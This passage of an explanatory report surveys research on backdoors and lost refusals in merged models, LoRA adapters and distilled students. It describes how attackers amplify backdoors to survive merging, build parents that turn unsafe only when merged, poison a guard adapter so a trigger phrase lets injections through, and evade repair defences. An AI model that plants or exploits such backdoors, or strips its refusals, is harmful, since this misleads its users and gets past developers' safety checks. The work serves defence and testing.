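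The BadMerging attack was least effective when all ten models had been trained on the same CIFAR100 task. Pawlak and colleagues explain that models trained for the same task change many of the same weights, so the clean models interfere with the backdoor. Task vectors for unrelated tasks hardly overlap, so they interfere less. Language models are more often merged to combine unrelated tasks, such as maths, law and long-document work. The six-model merge also gave each parent a larger weight (0.2 instead of 0.1), so the difference in tasks may not explain the whole gap in attack success.

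A person checking the attacker's model before merging would have had little evidence of the backdoor. In Yuan and colleagues' main experiment, the backdoored model scored 80.8% on its advertised task, the same as a clean model. Merging by task arithmetic reduced the score on that task to 74.4%, compared with 77.8% for an entirely clean merge, but a user would need to make the clean merge to notice the difference. Accuracy on the other two tasks was within about a point of the clean merge.

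Yuan and colleagues also found that the backdoor worked every time when they merged anywhere from two to six models. It worked reliably with the bad parent's share as low as 0.2, but rarely at lower shares. A rare word triggered it every time, a whole sentence about 87% of the time, and an unusual character only a little more than half the time. The backdoor also survived a merge with two third-party maths models, one of them from Nvidia. Fine-tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples left the success rate at 100%.

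### Why some backdoors survive and others don't

These two sets of results are consistent. In the toy example, a backdoor fires if the trigger's effect, multiplied by the parent's weight, is larger than the model's preference for its normal answer. An ordinary backdoor only has to work in the model where the attacker planted it. Once it works there every time, further training does little to strengthen it, so it may be too weak to fire after merging. The attackers in these studies made the effect much stronger than it had to be in the parent, so enough of it remained after dilution. The bad parent's weight still matters, as the drop below 0.2 shows, but the threshold is lower.

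Amplifying a backdoor more strongly can damage the model that carries it. Yuan and colleagues tested LoBAM, an earlier attack that also amplifies a backdoor. At a moderate setting, the attack's success rate after merging was close to zero. At a stronger setting, it was 100%, but the model that the attacker would have had to upload scored 0% on its own task, so nobody would knowingly merge it. *Merge Hijacking* avoided this problem by selecting the weight changes that mattered most to the backdoor and then training the model on its advertised task again.

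Some of what looks like a defect surviving a merge is a weakness that was already in the public base model. Pawlak and colleagues distinguish an *injected* trigger, a fixed pattern that has no effect until a model is trained to respond to it, from an *inherent* trigger, a pattern that exploits such an existing weakness. BadMerging uses inherent triggers. Pawlak and colleagues found that these worked even on merges made entirely from clean models, whereas injected triggers had no effect there. An inherent trigger is therefore partly an ordinary adversarial input, crafted to fool the base model and anything built on it.

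The table's 99.9% attack success rate for BadMerging in the six-model merge includes some images that would have fooled a clean merge as well, so it doesn't measure how much the backdoored parent contributed. The right comparison is with the same trigger on a merge without that parent. The Llama results are easier to interpret, since there is no reason for an ordinary rare word to make a clean model answer "merging".

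Merging may remove a backdoor that arose by accident or whose maker never considered merging, but it offers little protection against a competent attacker who planned for it. Such an attacker wouldn't need to know which models a user will merge or which method they will use, since Yuan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither.

### Subtracting a backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues also tried to weaken backdoors by subtracting task vectors. If adding a task vector can give a model a behaviour, subtracting it should weaken that behaviour. A defender doesn't have the attacker's backdoor to subtract, but the researchers noticed that backdoors with different triggers changed the weights in partly similar ways. So they trained an image model with their own simple backdoor, triggered by a white square in the corner. They took the difference between that model's weights and a clean model's,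 and subtracted it from the weights of the merged model.

The subtraction weakened the unknown backdoor without removing it. In a merge of ten models, it reduced BadMerging's attack success rate from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR100 and from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet100, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. Subtracting more reduced the rates to 11.1% and 50.7%, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. The milder subtraction barely weakened the stronger, combined backdoor, whose success rate fell from 97.2% to 94.7% on CIFAR100 and stayed above 99% on ImageNet100.

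A backdoor that still works half the time is a serious problem, and the method is presented as a simple baseline for others to improve on. It may depend on inherent triggers, since backdoors that exploit the same weaknesses in one base model would naturally resemble each other. The method was tested only on image classifiers, so we don't know whether backdoors in language models have enough in common for it to work on them.

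Users sometimes subtract task vectors to remove unwanted behaviour. For example, someone might subtract the task vector of a model trained on toxic text to make another model less toxic. An ordinary backdoor in a downloaded task vector survives only if the user adds the vector, but Hsu and colleagues built a backdoor that works in both cases. It combines one backdoor that is active when the vector is added with another that is active when it is subtracted. They report almost perfect attack success rates on image models and on five language models with between 7 and 14 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Phi-4. Two defences designed for task arithmetic failed against it, mainly because they badly damaged the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

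### When one parent has lost its refusals

Merging affects lost refusals differently from backdoors because a lost refusal is a missing behaviour rather than an added one. A raw base model generally hasn't learned to refuse, so an aligned fine-tune's refusals are part of its task vector. Merging can dilute those refusals just as it dilutes a backdoor.

In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on a parent model's misalignment along with its expertise, so including one unaligned model could make the merged model unsafe.

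The toy example suggests that the outcome should depend on how many models are merged. Suppose that refusal is 3 logits ahead in each aligned parent, while compliance is 5 ahead in an abliterated one. An equal merge of one aligned and one abliterated model puts compliance ahead by 1. With two aligned models and one abliterated, refusal leads by a third of a logit, so the model would refuse only a little more often than not. With eleven aligned and one abliterated, refusal leads by 2.3. The sets of twelve models from the merging study in the previous section, each with one abliterated member, would be close to this last case if all the other members still refused, but many ordinary fine-tunes have also lost some of their refusals.

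Even merging two models from the same honest publisher can weaken safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examined merges of an instruction-tuned model with its base model, which people make because they can correct the overconfidence that instruction tuning tends to cause. It tested shares from 0.1 to 0.9 for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell until they levelled off near the base model's score, at roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen, so merging had removed some restraint without adding dangerous knowledge.

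*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that this creates no new risk for the public, because anyone can already download the base model and the merge should be at least as safe. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, because a person who wants toxic text gains nothing from the merge. It is less reassuring for the tenants' advice team, which chose an instruction-tuned model for its good behavior and whose users would see the difference.

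Researchers have proposed several ways to keep refusals intact during merging. Hammoud and colleagues generate examples of safe answers and use them, along with examples of the skills to be combined, to calculate how much weight to give each parent. This weighting aims to preserve safety as well as those skills, so a parent that damages safety tends to receive less weight.

Other methods add safety from a separate model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) starts from versions of Llama 3 that specialize in medicine or finance and are less safe than a general assistant. Its method, MergeAlign, combines the specialist's task vector with that of an aligned model. The resulting models were safer and kept their specialist skills. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, SafeMERGE,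 which merges only selected layers.

The survey also points out that anyone can reverse this arithmetic. If adding an alignment task vector makes a model safer, subtracting it can produce an unaligned version without any training. The survey also describes a trade-off in safety merging. Subtracting biased or toxic behaviour aggressively tends to make the model less fluent, while subtracting less may leave the problem in place.

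All these remedies are most useful against defects caused by carelessness. A team that knows one parent refuses less than it should can lower that parent's weight in the merge or add an alignment vector, and then test whether the merged model refuses. The test is easy because missing refusals show up without a trigger.

### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

In each case so far, at least one parent has had a defect that someone could in principle have found before merging. A careful team might therefore test each parent and merge only those that pass. The toy example seems to support this plan. If refusal is ahead in both parents and the merging weights add up to 1, refusal's lead in the merged model is an average of two positive numbers, so it is also positive.

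The guarantee no longer holds if the merging coefficients add up to more than 1. Suppose refusal leads compliance by 3 logits in the base model and by 1 in each of two fine-tunes. Each task vector then reduces the lead by 2 logits. Adding both to the base at full strength reduces it by 4, which puts compliance ahead by 1, although all three original models refuse. Because real networks aren't linear, even a simple average can behave in ways that neither parent does.

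*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can train a set of models together so that a backdoor is inactive in each separate model but becomes active when they are merged. The trigger worked no more often than random guessing would before merging, and close to 100% of the time afterwards. The researchers tested this attack, MergeBackdoor, on image classifiers, the older text model BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral, using twelve datasets in all. Existing detection methods did not reliably identify the separate models as suspicious.

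An ordinary bad parent model can contaminate a merge by itself, but Wang and colleagues' attack uses models that do little harm until they are merged with each other. The attack worked with averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and also when they merged more than two models. It requires the user to choose the attacker's models together, which is harder to arrange than getting one bad model into a merge.

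*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrojanMerge, an attack that targets refusals instead of planting a triggered backdoor. It alters two models so that each still refuses most harmful requests, but their merge complies with most of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs from three model families, using the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

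| Family | Original parents | Altered parents | Merge of originals | Merge of altered parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 and 8.1 | 26.3 and 29.0 | 1.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 and 1.9 | 23.3 and 3.1 | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 and 21.9 | 23.1 and 26.2 | 24.0 | 85.4 |

Merging alone did not cause the damage. Merges of the original models gave harmful answers to between 1.9% and 24.0% of requests, about the same as the models they were built from. The rate for merges of altered models was between 71.9% and 85.4%.

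The altered Llama parents were less safe than the originals, although Li and colleagues describe the altered parents as comparable in safety. The first Llama 2 parent's rate of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3%, or from about 16 answers to about 137, and the first Llama 3 parent's rate rose from 1.0% to 23.3%. Anyone who compared these models with the originals would have noticed the change and had good reason to leave them out of a merge. The Mistral parents were about as safe as before on this test, though mainly because the originals already answered more than a fifth of the requests.

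A change of this size wouldn't necessarily reveal an attack. As the first section described, Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning often raises compliance by ten points or more, so a suspicious tester might mistake an altered Llama model for a carelessly fine-tuned one. This mistake wouldn't affect the decision about merging, because either explanation is a reason to reject the model.

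The altered models had also become less capable. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. The two Mistral parents fell from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%, and the Llama parents lost between 5 and 10 points each. Li and colleagues call the losses minimal, but anyone who ran the test would notice a 16-point drop. The largest drop was in Mistral, the only family whose refusal rates looked normal. In all three families, comparing the altered models with the originals on two standard tests would have revealed a problem. A better attack might avoid these side effects, and MergeBackdoor suggests that an attacker can hide a defect more thoroughly.

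The merging settings also favoured the attacker. Li and colleagues searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers wherever they did not specify them, so the figures in the last column are close to a worst case. The attack worked best when the two parents had similar weights in the merge and their task vectors were used at full strength. Scaling the combined task vector down to 0.4 left the Llama 3 merge giving harmful answers to only 20% of requests. When one Mistral parent had nine times the weight of the other, the rate fell from about 85% to 47%. Changing the merging method gave less protection, with average rates between 74% and 79% across the four methods tested, including TIES and DARE.

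Li and colleagues also tried Hammoud and colleagues' remedy on the altered models. It gave nearly all the weight to one parent. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the user wanted to combine two models and effectively got one of them back. But the result is also a useful warning. The safety data had shown that no balanced mixture of these two models was acceptable, and a user who saw such uneven weights would have reason to ask why.

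*Colluding LoRA* describes the same kind of attack with adapters that look harmless individually but weaken a model's refusals when combined.

A team that merges models therefore has to test the finished merge as well as the parts. This is enough to catch TrojanMerge, because a model that complies with more than 70% of harmful requests will fail any ordinary refusal test. If an uploader names the parents and the settings, a downloader can also recompute the merge and check that the published file matches. However, a merge of two TrojanMerge models would pass that check. MergeBackdoor is harder to catch, because the merged model misbehaves only when the trigger is present.

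## What does a reused adapter bring with it?

An adapter is normally applied to its base model at full strength, so whatever its maker trained into it carries over in full. That can include a backdoor, or a loss of refusals that the maker never noticed. When people merge whole models instead, each parent's defects weaken as its share gets smaller.

### How a small file changes a large model

LoRA adds a second matrix to each weight matrix that it adapts. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, give the standard formula:

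W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is a matrix from the base model, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the adapted version. B is d by r and A is r by k, so their product BA is the same size as W. The adapter's rank is r, and its maker chooses the scaling factor α. The file only has to store A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% of the roughly 16.8 million in W.

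A low rank limits the variety of the changes but not their size or reach, since BA can alter all 16.8 million weights. In the simplest case, rank 1, A is a single row, a, and B is a single column, b. For an input vector h, the adapter adds α(a·h)b to the matrix's output, where a·h measures how strongly h contains one particular feature. Suppose a·h is 0 for ordinary text and 5 when a trigger is present. The adapter then leaves the output unchanged for ordinary text but pushes it far in the direction b when the trigger appears. A backdoor needs little more than this, and a rank-16 adapter can hold sixteen such rules in every matrix it changes.

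A small change can also disable a model's refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in aligned models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. An adapter that weakens the activations along that direction can stop a model from refusing while leaving most of its other abilities intact.

### A guard model with a backdoor

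In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how much poisoned data such a backdoor needs. The adapters in the study turn a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a guard model that labels each prompt as benign or as an injection, which is text written to hijack the model that reads it. The poisoned training examples were injections labeled "benign" and preceded by the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard. Anyone who knew the phrase could then get injections past the guard.

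The clean training set had 546 examples. When 10 poisoned examples were added, one in 60 triggered injections got through, the same as for a clean adapter. With 25, all of them got through. Lelle then trained three adapters with different random seeds for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. The average attack success rate rose from 31% at 15 examples to 56% at 19 and 92% at 23. The results varied most at 22 examples, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes the variation mainly to which examples were poisoned, but the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so any of the three could be responsible.

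Average accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout, compared with 95.7% for a clean adapter.

Twenty-three examples made up about 4% of the training data. Because the number of clean examples never changed, the experiment can't show whether the count or the percentage matters. Souly and colleagues' pretraining results, described earlier, suggest it may be the count. An attacker who makes the adapter controls all the training data and can set both. The difference matters more for an honest maker who uses a large public dataset, because a couple of dozen bad records could be enough if the count is what matters.

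A larger base model made the attack easier, and a higher adapter rank did too. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 26%, and 15 produced 96%. With 25 poisoned examples on the 1.5B model, the success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. A low-rank adapter isn't safe, and an attacker can choose a higher rank, since accuracy on the guard's real task was about the same at all three ranks.

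### Which other phrases trigger it

Lelle also tried phrases that weren't in the training data. The table shows how often different kinds of phrase got an injection past the guard, for one adapter on each of two base models. Both adapters were trained on 25 poisoned examples with the same trigger.

| Phrase before the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% | 97% |
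| Other RFC references with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

In the Qwen model, the backdoor responds to the token "RFC" and hardly at all to the general form of a technical citation. In the Llama model, it responds mostly to the trigger's first word, "per". Phrases beginning with a lower-case "per" activated the backdoor 96% of the time, and even a phrase beginning with "perfunctory" activated it 90% of the time. The same poisoned data produced a different trigger in each model, and neither exactly matched the one the attacker chose.

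The Llama version is less well hidden because many ordinary messages begin with "per", and some would set it off. An attacker can avoid this, though perhaps only by chance. When Lelle trained the Qwen model on a longer trigger made of common English words, the backdoor worked 79% of the time on average, and none of the other kinds of phrase set it off. A tester who tries a varied list of phrases might therefore find one backdoor by luck but have no chance of finding another.

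### Detecting a bad adapter

Lelle built two detectors. The behavioural one puts about twenty phrases in front of known injections and measures how often each phrase changes the answer. It flags an adapter if one phrase changes the answer much more often than the others, or if the phrases overall change it unusually often. It perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones, even when the list lacked the exact trigger, as long as the list included other RFC references. Without any RFC references, its two measures caught 25 and 26 of the 30, missing only adapters whose backdoors were still unreliable.

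Neither version gave a false alarm, but neither could have, because Lelle set the threshold just above the highest score among the four clean adapters. The same threshold also worked on other base models, which is better evidence. It flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on Qwen 2.5 7B and all three on Llama 3.2 1B, and it passed the one clean adapter tested on each. The method was much less useful against the trigger made of common words. The measure meant to detect one unusually effective phrase failed completely there, because no phrase on the list resembled the trigger.

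The other detector examines the adapter's weights without running the model. It measures how much the size of the changes varies from one matrix to another. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, giving an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 7B model, the AUC fell to about 0.65 because the random seed affected the score more than the poisoning did. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70 on that model.

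On Llama, the original statistic did little better than chance, but four others perfectly separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones. There were only three of each, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly about one time in ten. Lelle tried several statistics, which made a perfect result by chance more likely.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether the weights also reveal what an adapter was trained to do. "Spectral" refers to a standard way of splitting BA into separate directions, each with its own strength. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, some by ordinary fine-tuning and others by preference training with the labels swapped, so that the model learned to prefer either the more harmful or the less helpful of two answers. A simple classifier using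 the strengths and directions distinguished all these groups without error.

In the comparison between healthy and harmful adapters, however, the classifier may have recognised the training method instead of the harm, because all the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning and the harmful ones came from preference training. The comparison between adapters trained on the two kinds of swapped labels avoids this problem, because both groups were trained with the same method, but its test set contained only five adapters.

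Models with adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 27% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11% for models with healthy adapters, and longer training generally increased compliance. The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, but this was mainly because the healthy and preference-trained adapters formed two separate clusters.

Paul then tested adapters made by a different method, which writes a change in the model's activations directly into the adapter's weights. The classifier rated them all healthier than every preference-trained adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. These adapters had broken the model so badly that it produced only gibberish, so the result is weak evidence about how the classifier would handle a working attack. But the failure suggests that a hub shouldn't rely on a classifier trained on one kind of bad adapter to catch another.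 Other detectors that use adapter weights, covered in a later section, have the same problem.

### A backdoor added to someone else's adapter

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tests LoRATK, an attack that combines a backdoored adapter with somebody else's useful one. The useful adapter changes only attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the backdoored one changes only feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Because they change different layers, combining them doesn't weaken either. Unlike the colluding adapters mentioned in the previous section, the backdoored adapter is harmful by itself. An attacker could train it once and combine it with many popular adapters.

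Lelle's results suggest why feed-forward layers alone are enough. In one backdoored adapter, Lelle replaced the output of one type of feed-forward matrix, in four neighbouring layers, with the output from a clean adapter. The attack success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Replacing one type of attention matrix in the same way never brought it below 47%.

In the survey's test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 98% to 99% of 99 jailbreak prompts before the backdoored adapter was added, and 9% to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy on a reading test fell by only about one percentage point. The attack success rate was higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 95% to 96%, but that model had refused at most 2% of the prompts before the attack and refused 4% to 5% after it. The test counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so according to the survey, a high attack success rate means little without the refusal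 rate from before the attack.

The Llama model's low starting refusal rate probably comes from the prompts or the useful adapter, because the model refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests before any tampering in two other experiments in the same survey. A tester therefore needs to measure the starting rate with the same prompts and set-up as the attack. For Qwen, the survey doesn't report how the attacked model answered the same requests without a trigger, so the drop could be a general loss of refusals instead of a backdoor.

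### When the training data is harmless

Qi and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Newer measurements show that the damage varies widely. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, described in the first section, training on general instruction data severely weakened refusals, while training on school mathematics and medical questions had almost no effect. The survey reports refusal rates before and after three other kinds of training.

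| Training data | Weights trained | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 harmless instructions | Adapter | 82% to 95% | 100% to 99% |
| 5,000 examples, 250 of them harmful | Adapter | 82% to 4% | 100% to 6% |
| 10 harmless questions and answers, repeated many times | Whole model | 74% to 6% | 100% to 22% |

In the first row, harmless data did no damage, and the Llama model even refused more often afterwards. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who also trained adapters on general instructions. The two experiments used different models and examples, and the survey made only one pass through its data, any of which could explain the difference. The last row shows that harmless content doesn't guarantee safety. It comes from a deliberate attack that made the model memorise its ten examples. Adapter makers wouldn't normally train that way, though someone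 with a very small dataset might come close by accident. The middle row is a warning to anyone who trains on an unfiltered public dataset, since only one example in twenty was harmful.

Training on harmless data probably weakens refusals because the model answers the request in every example. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the damaged models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

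The tenants' advice team from the first section faces a different version of the problem because its base model has only had pretraining, so any refusals must come from the adapter. Arazzi and colleagues tested this with seven pretrained models from four families and adapters for eight subjects, including law and medicine. With adapters trained only on their subject, the models gave harmful answers to about 70% of harmful requests. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the same training data, the models did so for 1.4%. The subject-only adapters hadn't damaged the models' safety, but a team that expected a legal adapter to produce a safe legal assistant would be just as badly off as if they had.

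Subject adapters were also tested on models that already had instruction training, and 54% of harmful requests succeeded. That rate is worrying, but the study doesn't report one for the same models without adapters, so it isn't clear how much of it the adapters caused.

### Two ways to repair an adapter

The surest remedy is to retrain the adapter with safety examples included, but someone who downloads an adapter rarely has its training data. Neural weight translation (Arazzi and colleagues) and LoRA-Patch (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both work without that data. The first is meant to add missing refusals, and the second to suppress backdoors.

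| | Neural weight translation | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The adapter's weights, once | The model's activations, whenever it runs |
| What the user needs | A translator already trained for the same base model | A trusted base model that refuses, and small sets of harmful and harmless prompts |
| Harmful requests that succeed | About 70% before, 13% after | With a trigger, 74% to 78% before, 39% to 50% after |
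| Cost in accuracy | 3.7 points on average | 1.4 to 2.3 points on school mathematics |
| If the attacker knows the defence | No protection in the one full test | Less than half as effective |

To build the translator, Arazzi and colleagues trained many adapters twice, once on subject data alone and once with safety data added. They then trained a neural network to predict the safer version's weights from the original's. The network combines two translators, one that makes small changes and a more forceful one that tends to make every adapter alike, and it adjusts the mix for each matrix. Used alone, the forceful translator lowered accuracy by 23 points, mostly because the models began refusing harmless questions. On ordinary questions, the repaired adapters' answers were about 88% similar to the originals', which the researchers use as a measure of retained knowledge.

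Simpler repairs apply one fixed safety correction to every adapter. In these tests, the best of them removed about a quarter of the successful attacks, while the translator removed 85%. Arazzi and colleagues found that the corrections for different subjects pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the change that makes a medical adapter safe would do little for a legal one. Random differences between training runs may explain some of the variation in direction.

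The translator was less effective on adapters that other people had made. Across 14 adapters from Hugging Face, coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve improved and two got slightly worse. Out of 1,000 answers, 207 changed from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful. Five of the 14 adapters were designed to remove refusals from instruction-trained models, but the researchers tested them on pretrained ones, so their results don't show how well the repair would work in normal use.

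An attacker with a copy of the translator can defeat it. Arazzi and colleagues altered an adapter so that the translator would turn it back into the unsafe version. After translation, it answered 85% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for the unaltered adapter. The alteration is obvious when compared with the original adapter, because it pushes the weights in almost the opposite direction to the translator's correction, but an attacker has no reason to publish the original.

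LoRA-Patch works on the refusal direction described earlier. It compares the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, with and without the adapter. While the model is in use, it adds a fixed push towards the trusted model's refusal direction in the last eight layers. Preparing the patch takes about 15 seconds and doesn't require knowing the trigger. In Huo and colleagues' tests against five kinds of backdoor, LoRA-Patch did clearly better than further fine-tuning, pruning and a third defence, which left average attack success rates between 72% and 80%. It still let through at least two in five triggered requests.

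LoRA-Patch is sensitive to its settings. Applying it to the middle layers stopped both backdoors tested there but reduced accuracy on mathematics to zero. It was weaker on adapters trained for commonsense questions, where the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B fell only from 79% to 71%. Huo and colleagues also trained backdoored adapters to keep their refusal directions close to the base model's, which hides the difference that LoRA-Patch corrects. This reduced the average share of successful attacks that the patch removed from 56% to 22%.

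Because LoRA-Patch leaves the weights unchanged, the backdoor remains for anyone who merges or fine-tunes the model without the patch. LoRA-Patch also depends on the base model already refusing harmful requests, so it wouldn't suit the tenants' advice team. Neural weight translation fits their case better, if someone has published a translator for their exact base model. But Arazzi and colleagues tested it only on missing refusals, so the team couldn't rely on it to remove a backdoor.

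## What passes from a teacher model to its student?

A distilled student can inherit a defect only through the teacher's text or probabilities. Most backdoors with rare triggers don't transfer. Traits that affect the teacher's ordinary answers often do, and some transfer through text in which no reader could detect them.

### The two training objectives

Suppose the teacher answers a prompt with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Let cₖ be the context for token k, meaning the prompt plus the answer so far. Let p_T and p_S be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token. Training the student then means minimising one of these two losses:

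text loss = −Σₖ log p_S(yₖ | cₖ)

logit loss = Σₖ Σᵥ p_T(v | cₖ) log [p_T(v | cₖ) / p_S(v | cₖ)]

The text loss is low when the student gives a high probability to the tokens the teacher actually wrote. The logit loss compares the two models on every token v in the vocabulary, including tokens the teacher almost never chooses, and is zero only when all the probabilities match. (This comparison is called the KL divergence.)

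Suppose a defect raises the teacher's chance of starting an ordinary answer with "Sorry" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the student trains on 3,000 of the teacher's written answers, we would expect about three to start that way, which is too few for the student to learn much from. In logit distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, so all 3,000 examples include the raised probability.

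If the teacher samples its tokens in proportion to their probabilities, an unlimited amount of its text would reveal the same information as its logits. Text distillation is therefore a noisy version of logit distillation, and in a few thousand examples the noise hides small shifts in the teacher's probabilities.

### Why a rare trigger usually gets lost

A teacher with a perfectly disguised backdoor gives every token the same probability as a clean teacher would, unless the trigger is present. If the trigger never occurs in the training data, both losses are the same for the two teachers, and so are the students they produce. A backdoor can therefore reach a student only if the trigger appears in the data or the disguise is imperfect.

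*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero et al., 2025) tested this on six backdoored versions of Llama 2, each meant to answer harmful requests when its trigger was present. The researchers distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 Chat 7B by training the student to match the teacher's logits on Alpaca, a popular public instruction dataset. They then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the triggers.

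| Trigger | Teacher's attack success rate | Student's attack success rate | Student's false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several tokens | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several tokens together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A particular topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A code word at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

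No student's attack success rate reached 6%, and for three of the six it was no higher than the false trigger rate. The triggers appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, which left little for their students to inherit, so the best evidence is the last row, where the teacher gave a harmful answer to 93.3% of triggered requests and its student to 2.0%.

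The same teacher also answered 12.7% of harmful requests without any trigger, but its student answered only 1.3%. Alpaca consists mostly of harmless instructions, so the student was trained on few examples of the teacher answering harmful requests. Distillation can still weaken a student's refusals when the teacher is clean. When De Muri and colleagues distilled a clean Llama 3 teacher, the students gave harmful answers to about 10% of requests, and to about 20% if the training data was mathematics. This looks like the damage from harmless fine-tuning data described earlier.

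De Muri and colleagues then showed that testing only rare triggers understates the risk. When they built triggers from words that are common in distillation data, students inherited backdoors with attack success rates of up to about 60%. The common words slightly shifted the teacher's probabilities towards the hidden behaviour, and logit distillation copied that shift. Many of these backdoors also passed to students trained on a different dataset from the one the attacker had expected.

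A backdoor can pass from a teacher to a student made by a different developer. In one test, a backdoor that made Llama 2 answer in French passed to a Mistral student, which answered in French on 68.6% of prompts with the trigger and 3.3% of those without it. A backdoor that made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests did not pass to Mistral. That student became less safe regardless of the trigger, giving harmful answers to 20.7% of requests with it and 21.1% without it.

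### When the training data contains the trigger

A team that collects prompts from the web may pick up some that contain the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Inherited or Learned?*. Their teachers, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, refused ordinary requests that contained a rare two-letter string. The students were smaller models from the same families, trained on 3,000 prompts with a mixture of the text and logit losses.

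The trigger had essentially no effect on students whose training data contained no triggered prompts. The backdoor usually passed to the student when 150 prompts, or 5% of the data, were triggered. When the trigger string came at the end of the prompt, students refused 95% to 97% of triggered inputs. The Qwen students did not learn the backdoor from 60 triggered prompts, so there seems to be a threshold between 60 and 150, at least for that model.

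The researchers also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with the fixed refusal as the answer to triggered prompts and human-written answers to the rest. The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well this way, refusing 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. A team that vetted its teacher carefully but took prompts and answers from a poisoned dataset would get the same backdoor.

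The Qwen students did need the teacher to learn the backdoor. They refused about 10% of triggered prompts without a teacher, 62% after training only on the teacher's text, and 95% after full distillation. Text alone can therefore pass on a backdoor if the trigger appears in the prompts. The Qwen students were also the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, which may be why they needed the teacher.

A student's backdoor can differ from its teacher's. Sumit and colleagues trained some Gemma teachers with the trigger only at the end of the prompt, but those teachers also responded to it in 44% to 89% of prompts where it was in the middle. Their students responded in only 10% to 14% of those prompts, but in 85% to 88% of prompts with the trigger at the end. Qwen teachers trained in the same way refused after almost any two-letter string, while their students refused after the wrong strings 44% of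 the time. Someone who knew how the teacher's backdoor worked could test the student with the trigger in the wrong position and mistakenly conclude that it was clean.

### Four channels compared

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two hidden properties in the same set-up. One was a backdoor that made the teacher refuse ordinary requests. The other was knowledge of two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA (graduate level) and ARC-Challenge (school level), on which the researchers had trained other teachers. They distilled each teacher by text and by logits, using either its answers to everyday questions from the Dolly dataset or number sequences it had written. The Qwen and Gemma families each had two students, one the same size as the teacher and one smaller.

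| Channel | Triggered prompts refused, average | Highest single result | Average gain on GPQA, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, number sequences | 2.1% | 5.5% | 3.2 |
| Text, Dolly answers | 1.3% | 3.0% | 4.8 |
| Logits, number sequences | 9.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 |
| Logits, Dolly answers | 31.0% | 85.5% | 4.8 |

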